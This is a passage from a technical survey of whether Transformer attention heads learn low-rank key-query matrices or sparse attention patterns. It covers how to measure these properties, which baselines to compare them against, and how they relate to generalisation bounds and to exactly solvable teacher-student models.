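The exact rank is of little use after training, because almost no singular value of a trained matrix is exactly zero. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of trained layers that draws on random matrices, expects well-trained rectangular weight matrices to have full rank. Researchers therefore use softer counts. For singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, the common ones are

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

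entropy effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

95% pseudo-rank = the smallest k for which s₁ + … + sₖ is at least 95% of the total.

Suppose a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 22, so the stable rank is 22/16, or about 1.4. The values add up to 8, so their shares of the total are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. The entropy of these shares is 1.75 bits, which gives an effective rank of 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. The three largest values make up only 87.5% of the total, so the 95% pseudo-rank is 4.

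Some papers apply the last two formulas to squared singular values, which gives the small ones less influence. The table adds these variants and the matrix from the weight decay section that has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1.

| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 10 and a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.4 | 2 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 2.3 | 20 |
| Entropy effective rank | 3.4 | 89 |
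| 95% pseudo-rank, squared values | 3 | 91 |
| 95% pseudo-rank | 4 | 96 |
| Exact rank | 4 | 101 |

The stable rank drops as soon as one direction dominates. The 95% pseudo-rank drops only when the small singular values almost disappear, which a nuclear-norm penalty should cause. If the stable rank is low and the pseudo-rank is high, a few directions dominate W but training has not removed the others.

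None of these measures changes when all singular values are multiplied by the same factor. They therefore do not measure the scale of W, which strongly affects the attention pattern.

### Choosing a measure of sparsity

For attention patterns, the usual measure is the entropy of each row, −Σ aₜ log₂ aₜ. For the pattern (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) this is

0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.36 bits.

Raising 2 to this power gives about 2.6 effective tokens. Attention spread evenly over four tokens would give 4, and attention entirely on one token would give 1.

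Entropy depends heavily on the tail of the pattern. If a head puts 0.7 on one token and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over a thousand tokens, the entropy is 3.9 bits, or about 15 effective tokens, even though the top token gets the same share as in the earlier short pattern. The measure 1 / Σ aₜ² mostly reflects the top token, giving 1.9 for the short pattern and 2.0 for the long one. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) uses the same sum of squares in an indicator called concentration. Reporting both measures shows whether two heads differ in the share given to the top token or in the tail.

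Sequence length also affects attention entropy. In a language model each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the entropy of the fifth token's row cannot exceed log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, whatever the head has learnt. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on longer sequences have lower attention entropy. The comparison is fair because the models are evaluated on sequences of the same length, and their ordering is the same at several such lengths.

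One should also compute the entropy of each attention pattern before averaging over sequences. If a head attends only to the first token in one sequence and only to the second in another, each pattern has an entropy of 0 bits, but the average of the two patterns has an entropy of 1 bit.

### Choosing the baseline

The most basic comparison for a pseudo-rank k is with the head dimension m. Kobayashi et al. and Han et al. report k as a share of the number of singular values, and that share depends on which singular values one counts. In Llama 2 7B, W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but it has at most 128 nonzero singular values because m is 128. A pseudo-rank of 120 would therefore be 94% of the maximum for the head but only 3% of the embedding size. The 3% figure is low because the designers chose a small head dimension before training, so it isn't evidence that training reduced the rank.

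Even a random matrix falls below its cap on the softer measures, because its singular values are unequal. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their range. If a d × m matrix has independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ², and d is at least m, then for large matrices the singular values lie between

σ√d × (1 − √(m/d)) and σ√d × (1 + √(m/d)).

For the K of one head in Llama 2 7B, m/d is 1/32, so the singular values range from 0.82 to 1.18 times σ√d, compared with 0 to 2σ√d for a square matrix.

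Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared language models with this law. At the start of training, the matrices of a Pythia model followed it. After training, the query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the range for a random matrix, while the attention-output matrix, which writes the head's result back into the embeddings, mostly stayed close to that range. Singular values outside the range are a sign that a matrix has learnt something, but they don't imply that it has low rank, because the bulk of the other singular values remains.

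W is a product of two matrices, K and Q, so the law applies to each of them but not directly to W. The spectrum of W has to be calculated by combining their spectra, as *Transforming Rank* (2026) does for a product of matrices in feed-forward layers. The calculation assumes that the directions of the two factors are unrelated, which is exactly true at initialisation. In the feed-forward layers of a trained GPT-2 Medium, an alignment score that equals 1 for unrelated factors averaged 0.96, although it was about 5 for the twenty most aligned directions. The same may not hold for K and Q, so it would need to be checked.

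For untrained matrices with the shapes used in Llama 2 7B, these laws give approximately the following values.

| Untrained matrix | Cap | Stable rank | Entropy effective rank | 95% pseudo-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W of one head | 128 | 81 | 127 | 120 |
| Query matrices of all heads in a layer | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3,300 | 3,150 |

A matrix of random numbers can have a stable rank of 81 out of 128, which could be mistaken for a mild low-rank bias. Even without training, the stable rank of the combined query matrices is only a quarter of its maximum.

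The random baseline can be wrong when σ is estimated from the trained matrix. The overall variance of the entries includes whatever the model has learnt, so the median singular value can be used instead, since a few large values hardly affect it. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, used the median for 11 pretrained models and counted every singular value above the resulting edge as an outlier. For a square matrix, they take half the median squared singular value as the noise variance, but in a purely random square matrix this is only about a third of the true variance. The standard formula then gives an edge for the squared singular values that is also about a third of the correct value, and about 31% of the singular values of pure noise lie above it.

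A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would therefore have about 1,290 "outliers". Dewage and colleagues report an average of 1,519 per layer in the query matrices of Llama 2 7B and 1,392 in the value matrices, so most of the count probably comes from the threshold. Running the same procedure on a random matrix of the same shape would have shown this.

They do warn that the threshold is approximate and that the values below it aren't pure noise. When they set 7,013 below-threshold singular values of Llama 3 8B's value matrices to zero, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, which is chance level.

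The most complete baseline is an untrained copy of the model, with the same architecture and initialisation, run on the same text. It accounts for the cap, the distribution of the initial weights and the geometry of the inputs, and it takes very little compute because it needs no training. It also works for attention patterns, where no simple formula gives the expected entropy in deeper layers. It can't separate the effects of weight decay, the margin and the data, because all of them are absent from the copy.

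### Averages that hide the heads

Kobayashi and colleagues average the pseudo-rank over the heads of a layer, and in their vision Transformer over all layers as well. This is reasonable for detecting a general effect of weight decay, but the average can be far from the value for any individual head. If half the heads have a stable rank of 2 and the other half 80, the average is 41.

The effective rank of W differs widely between layers in some real models. Yoon (2026), in *The Entropic Bound for Transformers*, trained two-layer Transformers on six kinds of text. In the largest model, the effective rank was about 13 to 19 in the first layer and 30 to 44 in the second. A mean over the two layers would misrepresent both. Plotting one point per head avoids this problem and shows whether a change in the mean comes from every head or only a few.

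### Attention sinks that look like selection

A head's attention entropy is near zero when it attends almost entirely to the one relevant token, but also when it sends nearly all its attention to a sink regardless of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats it as an advantage that entropy reveals sinks even when they are not at the first position. This sensitivity to sinks is a drawback for measuring whether heads select useful tokens.

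Suppose the first token is a sink and receives the 0.7 in the pattern (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). If we leave it out and rescale the other weights to add up to one, each remaining token gets a third. The head then has three effective tokens out of three, so it attends equally to all the tokens that carry content.

The architecture affects how common attention sinks are. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained language models with about 7 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time. When they raised the head dimension from 8 to 128, their measure of how common sinks are rose from 4.1% to 46.0%. It also rose from 11.0% to 52.1% when they kept the total width fixed and replaced 512 heads of dimension 8 with 16 heads of dimension 256.

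The proposed explanation is geometric. The keys of sink tokens are nearly the same in every text and occupy only one or two dimensions. A wider head has more room to keep them apart from the other keys, so it can give them consistently higher scores. Head dimension also caps the rank of W. Wide heads would therefore tend to have higher rank and sparser attention patterns than narrow ones, but neither difference would be evidence that gradient descent prefers low rank or relevant tokens.

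Sinks also grow with training. When Sun and colleagues doubled the amount of training text, their sink measure rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, and perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, fell from 10.1 to 9.5. Sinks could therefore produce a correlation between lower entropy and better predictions without any improvement in how the model selects tokens. A researcher who tracked only entropy could easily attribute the better predictions to selection.

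Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove the problem, because full stops and line breaks can act as sinks too. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports tests in which each head had an extra trainable sink that competed with the real tokens. The extra sink took over much of the sink attention in some heads, but the first token stayed dominant in others.

Sparse attention can also exist without sinks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its attention becomes sparse. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers, while in the sparse version it is approximately zero from the sixth layer onwards. A single number cannot measure both sparsity and sinks, so it makes sense to report the share of attention on sinks separately from the entropy, as *Deconstructing Attention* does for the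 first token.

Another useful test is to replace the text with random tokens. If the attention pattern stays the same, the head is responding to position or to an attention sink, not to content.

### High-rank matrices that see few directions

The rank of W describes how the head would treat every possible input, but real inputs may vary in only a few directions. Suppose W is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, for which every measure of rank gives 4. Suppose also that the tokens and queries vary independently along the four coordinates, with variances 4, 2, 1 and 1. The score adds up one product per coordinate, and the typical sizes of these products are 4, 2, 1 and 1. On these inputs, the head behaves like the matrix in the worked example, which has a stable rank of 1.4.

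In general, one makes this adjustment by multiplying W on both sides by the square root of its inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The adjusted rank is probably lower than the plain rank in trained models. Staats and colleagues cite earlier work in which Transformer features often had low rank while the weights did not. They also found that the largest singular directions of the trained query, key and value matrices each overlap strongly with some eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix. Their overlap measure does not account for how much the inputs vary along that eigenvector. If the inputs vary a lot along it, large weights multiply large inputs, and both concentrate the scores.

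Yoon goes further and argues that the rank of W is the wrong quantity on its own. An attention head's scores for a sequence form the matrix X W Xᵀ, where the rows of X are the embeddings, so how the head mixes tokens depends on the input. In one experiment, the target mixed tokens with a fixed matrix of rank 3. A model with a fixed mixing matrix of rank 3 fitted it, but attention without softmax had an excess error of 69.4. The error hardly fell when W had full rank (69.1) or when softmax was added (68.7).

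This part of the argument is correct but unsurprising, because the attention models had no position encoding. Their scores could depend only on the contents of the tokens, and the target did not.

In July 2026, Yoon published a proposal to define the rank of a task as the smallest rank of W with which attention can perform it. In the tests, an attention layer with a known W generated the targets from sequences of 16 tokens with 32 numbers each. Models whose W had the true rank reduced their error to the noise level, while models with a rank one lower made clearly larger errors. Larger models ended with an effective rank close to the true one, for example 8.15 for a true rank of 8. But these models started from small weights, chosen to encourage low rank, so this is weak evidence that training finds the right rank in general.

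The approach failed on real text. The rank that Yoon predicted from the data was negatively correlated with the rank of the trained W (r = −0.27). The measured rank was instead correlated with the final loss (r = −0.79), and was higher for texts that the model fitted well. Measures that took the inputs into account, including the rank of the attention patterns, barely differed between texts. One independent researcher wrote the paper, and its positive results come only from small synthetic tasks. It gives a good reason to look at inputs as well as weights, but doesn't provide a tested measure for language models.

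The evidence is stronger for one kind of head. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in which each token attends strongly to itself or to the token a fixed number of places before it. They call these heads slash-dominant because the attention forms a diagonal line in the pattern. For Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they collected the queries and keys of all tokens in a text, before position encoding, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrices.

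In slash-dominant heads with offsets of up to four tokens, the largest singular direction of either the queries or the keys accounted on average for more than 90% of the sum of squared entries, a stable rank below about 1.1. Other heads had much higher ranks, as did the weight matrices and embeddings that produced these queries and keys. The low rank comes from how the weights and inputs combine, so measuring the weight matrices K and Q alone would have missed it.

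Cheng and colleagues trace the cause in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings have a similar component along one shared direction, and K and Q mainly pick out that direction. In Qwen, large constant terms added to every query and key have the same effect. The researchers haven't traced the cause in later layers in as much detail. When they replaced 500 long documents with random tokens, the heads largely kept their pattern, which supports the conclusion that these heads respond to position.

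We can conclude little from this finding about a low-rank bias in how heads select content, because Cheng and colleagues did not subtract the mean key before computing singular values. Without position encoding, a large component shared by all keys adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. Any selection by content then depends on the small remainder, whose rank they did not measure. With rotary position encoding, the shared component matters because the rotation varies with distance, which produces the diagonal line. The evidence is strong for these heads in three models, and it shows that a head can have nearly rank-one keys even when its attention does not depend on what the tokens mean.

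### A short checklist

1. Name the object. For W, compute K Qᵀ for each head, and state how you treated rotary encoding and the initial weights.
2. Give the stable rank and the 95% pseudo-rank, and say whether you squared the singular values.
3. Compare the result with the head dimension, with a product of random matrices of the same shape, and with an untrained copy.
4. Plot every head before averaging.
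5. For attention patterns, fix the sequence length, compute the entropy row by row, and repeat the calculation without the sinks.
6. Weight W by the covariance of its real inputs, and check whether the pattern survives on random tokens.

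## Turning low rank or sparsity into a bound on test error

A head with a low-rank W or a sparse attention pattern can still select the wrong tokens in a new sequence, so finding either structure does not show that it helps the model generalise. The usual argument for a benefit is that a model able to compute only a few functions is unlikely to fit many training sequences by chance, so if it does fit them, it has probably learned the rule. Generalisation bounds make this argument precise by limiting how far test loss can exceed training loss.

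### How the counting works

Suppose training has to choose among N functions, that someone fixed this list before seeing the data, and that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. With n independent training sequences, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that all N functions satisfy

|test loss − training loss| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

The guarantee has to cover all N functions at once, because training picks one after seeing the data and may pick one that fits by luck.

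In a sequence of T tokens, there are T possible heads that copy the token at one fixed position. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap between training and test error is 0.073 when T is a thousand and 0.094 when T is a million, so a thousandfold increase in the number of heads raises the limit by only 28%. For heads that use s positions, there are at most Tˢ ways to choose the positions, so the logarithm in the bound grows like s ln T, which is the basic reason to expect sparsity to help.

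A real head has infinitely many possible matrices W, so theorists use the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every function the head can compute is within ε of one of them on all the training sequences. Its logarithm replaces ln N, and the final bound combines the covering numbers for many values of ε.

None of these guarantees covers the longer sequences on which the absolute-position head of Singh and colleagues failed.

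### Free entries in a low-rank matrix

A 768×768 matrix W has 589,824 free parameters. If W has rank 64, it can be written as K Qᵀ, where K and Q are 768×64 matrices with 98,304 parameters between them. Multiplying K by an invertible 64×64 matrix and adjusting Q to compensate leaves W unchanged, so 64 × 64 = 4,096 of these parameters are redundant and 94,208 are free. In general, a d×d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) free parameters.

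Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, proves that this number limits the covering number. If W has rank at most r and largest singular value at most B, and every input has length at most Bₓ, then

ln(covering number) ≤ r(2d − r) × ln(C × B × Bₓ / ε),

where C is a universal constant. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the gap is about √(r(2d − r)/n). The table gives this figure for one head and ten million training sequences.

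| Rank of W (d = 768) | Free entries | √(free entries / n) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 589,824 | 0.243 |
| 64 | 94,208 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 12,224 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 1,535 | 0.012 |

A head dimension of 64 already guarantees the bound of 0.097 in the second row, whatever the training method. An implicit bias can explain only a further improvement, such as a drop to 0.035 if training reduces the rank to 8. We don't need to know the final rank in advance, because we can apply the bound to all 768 possible ranks, each with failure probability δ/768. This adds only ln 768 ≈ 6.6 to counts in the thousands.

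These figures are upper bounds, so a lower figure does not mean a lower test error. A rank-1 head that cannot represent the rule will have a high loss on both training and test sequences, with a small gap between the two.

The theorem also requires exact low rank, which trained matrices rarely have. Truong suggests keeping only the r largest singular values, which changes Wz by at most Bₓ times the next singular value. This can change the attention weights substantially. For example, the matrix from the measurement section has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, so its stable rank is 2. If tokens and queries have length 1, truncating it to rank one can shift the difference between two scores by up to 2, and the ratio of the two tokens' attention by a factor of up to e² ≈ 7.4. The rank-one bound then applies to the truncated head rather than the one training produced.

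Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, get a faster rate for Transformers with many layers. Their limit shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, and it depends on the sum of the ranks over all matrices in the model:

(constant / n) × (1 + Σ rᵢCᵢ ln(bᵢ²/ε²)) + constant × ε + approximation error.

Here rᵢ is the rank of the i-th matrix, and bᵢ collects the sizes of the matrices and inputs. The limit applies to excess risk, or how much worse the trained model does on new data than the best predictor in some reference class. The approximation error is the part of the excess risk that remains even for the best model with these ranks. Lower ranks shrink the sum but can raise the approximation error.

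With 94,208 free entries and ten million sequences, the faster rate gives about 0.009 instead of 0.097, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With fewer than 94,208 sequences, both figures are above 1, so the faster rate doesn't help.

Li and colleagues assume that training finds the lowest training loss possible within the limits on rank and size. Tarzanagh and colleagues showed that gradient descent on attention can instead settle on a worse, locally optimal token. Li and colleagues also assume that the covering number for low-rank matrices is a constant times r. By Truong's count, that constant must include the factor 2d − r, which is 1,472 in the example above, so the sum of ranks looks much smaller than the quantity that matters. The main text of Li and colleagues' paper gives no numerical value for any bound.

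### Counting by the size of W

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, contrast bounds like Truong's, which have the number of parameters as a factor and the matrix norms inside a logarithm, with norm-based bounds, which swap the two. Norm-based bounds are better suited to models with far more parameters than data, and to training that keeps norms small.

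Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved the first influential bound of this type for attention. Their main step uses a property of the softmax. If no score changes by more than some amount, then the attention shares change by at most twice that amount in total, however many tokens there are. To approximate a head on n sequences of T tokens, it is therefore enough to approximate the score of each token separately. That amounts to approximating a linear function at nT points, and for linear functions of limited size the cost grows only with ln(nT). For one head they get

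ln(covering number) ≲ (d × size of tokens × size of matrices)² × ln(nT) / ε².

The bound on the gap is roughly the square root of this expression, without the ε², divided by √n. With several layers, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth, unless every matrix has a largest singular value of at most 1. Trainable position embeddings can make the dependence on T linear.

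Edelman and colleagues then asked which functions a head of limited size can represent. Suppose the label depends on only s of T input bits. A head can attend about equally to those s positions, and a feed-forward network can compute the label from the result. They call this ability sparse variable creation. The query matrix needs a Frobenius norm of order ln(Ts), and the head's other matrices need norms of order s. An AND or an OR of the s bits needs no feed-forward network. An arbitrary function of them needs one with norms of order 2ˢ, so the guarantee is useful only when s is much smaller than ln T. Together with the bound, these results imply that the number of sequences needed to learn such a function grows only logarithmically with T.

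They tested this with a Transformer that had to learn the AND of three bits at unknown positions among T random bits. The number of training sequences it needed grew more slowly than T. At T = 400, it overfitted with 100 sequences and found the right rule with 200. There are 10.6 million ways to choose three positions out of 400, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so no method could reliably succeed with fewer than 24 sequences. The Transformer's 200 is within a factor of ten of that limit. This is good evidence that a Transformer can learn sparse rules from little data, but growth slower than T is a weaker finding than logarithmic growth.

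Having enough data doesn't guarantee that training will find the rule. To learn the parity of s hidden bits, full-batch gradient descent needs on the order of Tˢ steps. Edelman and colleagues saw Transformers learn three-bit parities at T = 10, 15 and 20 after long plateaus, but left open why gradient training succeeds.

A small W favours spread-out attention patterns, so it is misleading to describe the bound, as is sometimes done, as a bias of attention towards sparse functions. If W = 0, which has the smallest possible norm, the head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. To give one token half of the attention among a thousand, W has to put its score ln 999 ≈ 6.9 above the rest. Edelman and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed to learn sparse patterns grows only with the logarithm of T, but they do not prove that training prefers those patterns.

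### Removing the sequence length

Trauger and Tewari removed T from the bound entirely. W has d² entries however long the sequences are, so one can approximate the matrix itself instead of its effect on nT tokens. If the token vectors, the readout and the value–output matrices all have size about 1, the limit on the gap for one layer and one head is of order

(sum of the absolute entries of W) × √(2 ln(2d² + 1)) / √n,

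apart from a factor that grows like ln n. Truong later removed that factor. More heads multiply the limit by their number.

The bound can still depend on the sequence length through the norm of W. The construction for sparse functions needs a query matrix whose norm grows with ln(Ts), so the bound is independent of length only for rules that heads of constant norm can represent.

To test the prediction, Trauger and Tewari trained a small attention layer on 300 sequences, each labelled with the majority of nine hidden bits, with lengths from 20 to 200. They ran each length five times, took the best epoch of each run, and recorded the worst gap. Neither the gap nor the total size of the weights showed any trend with length. But the test could hardly have separated the two theories, because √ln(nT) rises by only 12% from T = 20 to T = 200, and random differences between runs could hide such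 a small effect.

This norm does not measure rank. The 768×768 identity matrix has rank 768, while a matrix with 1/768 in every position has rank one. Both have entries that add up to 768 and a largest singular value of 1, so they get the same guarantee. The guarantee is also weak, since getting the bound down to 0.1 would take about 1.6 billion training sequences, leaving out the ln n factor and the unknown constant.

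Truong combines the two ways of counting by using whichever is smaller at each ε. The norm-based count is smaller at coarse accuracy because it doesn't contain the number of entries, while the rank-based count is smaller at fine accuracy because it grows only with ln(1/ε). For d = 768 and rank 64, with all constants set to 1, the rank-based count becomes smaller once ε is below about 1/190 of the largest possible output. At rank 8, the threshold is about 1/60. A lower rank therefore tightens the combined bound mainly at fine accuracy, and the bound always keeps a term proportional to the norm of W.

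### Flat solutions to Boolean tasks

The bounds so far cover every matrix of a given rank or size, including ones that training would never reach. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which depends on the particular solution that training finds. The bound on test error is low if the parameters are small and the training loss stays low when random noise is added to them. Solutions with the second property are called flat.

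Lintilhac and Shaikh consider target functions of T bits that are weighted sums of ω parities. Each parity equals 1 if an even number of its D chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. They build by hand a two-layer Transformer that computes any such function, provided ω is at most T and all weights are positive. In the first layer, one position for each parity attends evenly to its D bits, and a feed-forward network turns the average into 0 or 1. The second attention layer adds up the parities. W has rank at most ω in the first layer, and the attention patterns that matter cover D tokens each, so the Transformer is both low-rank and sparse when ω and D are small.

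They show that the sharpness of this construction, which measures how quickly the loss rises under noise, is of order ωD³. If noise of standard deviation σ hits every parameter, the test loss is at most about

σ² × (constant × ωD³ + P) + √(2Σ²/n × (N²/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ))).

P corrects for how the sharpness changes under noise, and Σ measures how much the loss varies between inputs. N² is the squared size of the parameters, of order D³ + ωD(ln T)². One then picks the σ that gives the lowest bound.

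The theorem applies to any trained model that fits the training set perfectly and is both smaller and flatter than the construction. In the experiments, the trained models were roughly 100 times smaller and 100 times flatter. Training included weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units, so the result isn't evidence of a purely implicit bias. The trained models often worked differently from the construction.

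Their paper is unusual in calculating numerical values for its bound. For T = 20, D = 2, ω = 10 and a million training examples, the bound is 0.327, while a norm-based bound in the style of Edelman and colleagues gives 1.01. But there are only 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million possible 20-bit inputs, so a million random examples contain about 61% of them. The 0.327 also relies on a measured value for P. If P is instead bounded by theory alone, the bound on test error becomes informative only at about two billion examples, nearly 2,000 times the number of possible inputs.

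Under their proof's assumptions, even 0.327 is higher than the test loss of a model that always outputs the target's average. The proof limits the sum of the weights to √ω, which holds if the squared weights add up to at most 1. A parity of random bits has a variance of ¼, so the whole target then has a variance of at most ¼, and that model's test loss is at most 0.25. The result also depends on Σ, which they measured at between 0.01 and 0.1 and set to 0.01. At 0.1, the same formula gives more than 1.1, even without P.

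The bound does better at ranking tasks by difficulty. In models trained on 8,192 examples, the measured gap grew faster than linearly with D, and faster still when ω was larger, as the formula predicts. Some functions with D = 5 never converged and were replaced, so the hardest cases are missing from the comparison. I think this modestly supports the idea that low-rank, sparse rules are easier to learn from finite data, but it is no evidence that training favours them over other rules that fit the data equally well.

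### Low-rank updates in one layer

Some guarantees follow training step by step instead of assuming low-rank or sparse structure. A 2024 analysis of one-layer Transformers, which Truong cites, proves that both kinds of structure can emerge during training. The gradient updates have low rank under a particular model of the data.

The reason data can have this effect is visible in the gradient. For one sequence with query z, the update to W is proportional to

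(sum over tokens of aₜ × (γₜ − γ̄) × xₜ) zᵀ,

where γₜ is the payoff of token t and γ̄ is the average payoff, weighted by attention. This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. A thousand sequences could add up to a matrix of rank 1,000, but if their queries are all slightly noisy copies of five patterns, the total stays close to rank five, whatever the embedding size.

In such a case, gradient descent does produce low rank, and the low rank fits the task. But the five patterns were in the data before training began, so another optimiser that sums these gradients would reach much the same rank. The result is therefore better evidence that structured data leads to low rank than that training favours low-rank solutions among equally good ones. It also concerns only the change in W, not W itself.

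### Fitting wrong labels without harm

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, point out that the work on max-margin token selection leaves open whether max-margin solutions generalise. They study the harder case where some training labels are wrong. Overfitting is benign when a model fits those wrong labels and still does well on new data, even though one would expect memorising errors to hurt it.

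They train W and a single query vector p, shared by all sequences, and keep the readout fixed. Each sequence has one relevant token, which contains the signal of its true class plus random noise. A second token contains a weak signal of the opposite class, and the others contain either a weak signal of the true class or only noise. A small share η of the training labels is flipped at random. In a sequence with a flipped label, the head can reduce its loss by attending to the misleading second token.

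The outcome depends on n × SNR², where SNR is the length of the class signal divided by the typical length of the noise. When n × SNR² is large, the head attends to the relevant token in every sequence. Its predictions disagree with the flipped labels, and it makes almost no errors on new sequences with correct labels. When n × SNR² is small but the signal is above a minimum strength, the head fits every label, including the flipped ones, and still makes almost no errors on new sequences. In high dimensions, the noise in one sequence is nearly orthogonal to the noise in any other, so memorising it barely affects predictions on new sequences, while the class signal is common to all of them. Below the minimum strength, noise dominates and the head does badly on new data.

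Sakamoto and Sato ran one example of each case with 20 sequences of eight tokens and η = 0.2.

| Embedding size d | Length of signal | n × SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

The middle row shows benign overfitting, although 4 is not small. The theorem describes what happens when all quantities are very large. For benign overfitting, it requires SNR² to be far below 1/n but at least of order d^(−1/4), so d must be far above n⁴. That threshold is 160,000 dimensions for 20 sequences and a trillion for a thousand sequences. The simulation shows that benign overfitting also occurs well outside the range the proof covers.

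The theorem also predicts that the head fits the training labels early but takes longer to do well on new sequences. The time this takes contains the factor exp(1/(n × SNR²)), which is about 150 at n × SNR² = 0.2. This delay resembles grokking. Someone who stopped training as soon as the training loss was low would see harmful overfitting, even in a run that would later generalise well.

In all three cases, the head behaves like a rank-one matrix because every sequence has the same query p. It also learns to concentrate on particular tokens, which in the harmful case can contain only noise. The strength of the signal in the data, rather than low rank or sparse attention, separates the head that generalises from the one that does not.

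Results on real data are mixed. Sakamoto and Sato reinitialised the last attention layer of pretrained image and text models and trained only that layer for 2,000 epochs, with 10% of the labels flipped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training loss was almost zero and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000. On AG-news, which sorts news articles by topic, the model also fitted the flipped labels, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6%.

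The counting bounds can't explain benign overfitting either. In the middle row of the table, the head fits every training label, including the 20% that are flipped, but it would disagree with 20% of new labels flipped at the same rate. Any valid bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be at least 0.2, even though the head predicts the true label of every new example.

### When W grows without limit

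Max-margin training sends the norm of W to infinity, while norm-based bounds require it to stay finite. This is harmless for a linear classifier, because dividing w by its length changes no predictions and the bound can be applied to the rescaled classifier. But rescaling an attention head's W changes its attention weights. In the 2×2 example from the section on margins, dividing the nuclear head's W by 5 cuts its attention to the correct token from 99.3% to 73%.

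One can partly fix this by replacing a head that has an enormous W with one of moderate size that behaves almost identically on the training sequences, then applying a norm-based bound to the replacement. The replacement's W is the max-margin matrix, whose margin is 1, multiplied by R. The tokens other than the selected one then get at most (T − 1)e^(−R) of the attention in total, which is about 1% for a thousand tokens and R = 11.5. The bound is proportional to the norm of the max-margin matrix, which the implicit bias makes small. This is the strongest argument for a direct link between the bias and generalisation.

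Training K and Q separately is expected to minimise the nuclear norm, but the bounds on test error use other norms. Trauger and Tewari's bound uses the sum of absolute entries, which for a d × d matrix can be up to d times the nuclear norm. The 768 × 768 matrix with 1/768 in every position, for example, has a nuclear norm of 1 but a sum of 768. A small nuclear norm may therefore still give a useless guarantee.

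The other gap is that the replacement can behave differently from the trained head on new sequences. Suppose the max-margin matrix gives the wrong token a lead of 0.1 in a new two-token sequence. The wrong token then gets 76% of the attention at R = 11.5 and more than 99.99% at R = 100. The head at R = 11.5 splits its attention more evenly when the lead is narrow, so a guarantee on its test loss does not carry over to the trained head.

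Rank-based counting is less sensitive to this problem because the size of W appears only inside a logarithm. A norm of a million multiplies the bound by about √(ln 1,000,000) ≈ 3.7. This advantage holds only if the direction of W has exactly low rank. If the rank is only approximately low, the small singular values grow along with the large ones, and so does the error from leaving them out. Except in special cases, the proofs for gradient flow on K and Q do not guarantee that the exact rank of this direction is below the number of training sequences.

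## Checking the link in a model that can be solved exactly

The bounds in the last section limit how large a low-rank head's test error can be, but most are too loose to predict it. For a simple enough head, the error can be calculated. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that allows this, and *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, by much of the same group, then worked out what training with weight decay does in that model. The second paper's equations give both the singular values of the trained key–query matrix and the test error, for any amount of data.

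### One head that teaches another

The training data come from a "teacher" head with a fixed key–query matrix S₀ of known rank p₀. Each sequence has T tokens, and each token consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The teacher computes the score xₐᵀS₀x_b/√d for every pair of tokens, subtracts the mean from each token's score with itself, adds noise of strength Δ and applies the softmax. The resulting attention pattern is the sequence's label. In a second version, the label is the average of the tokens weighted by this pattern, and simulations gave the same test errors for both.

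A "student" head then learns from n labelled sequences. Its keys and queries are tied, which means that Q = K, so W equals KKᵀ up to a constant. A matrix of this form is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and its eigenvalues are also its singular values. The same holds for S₀. Training minimises

sum over sequences of (student's attention pattern − teacher's)² + λ‖K‖².

Since ‖K‖² is the nuclear norm of KKᵀ, weight decay on K again penalises the nuclear norm of W.

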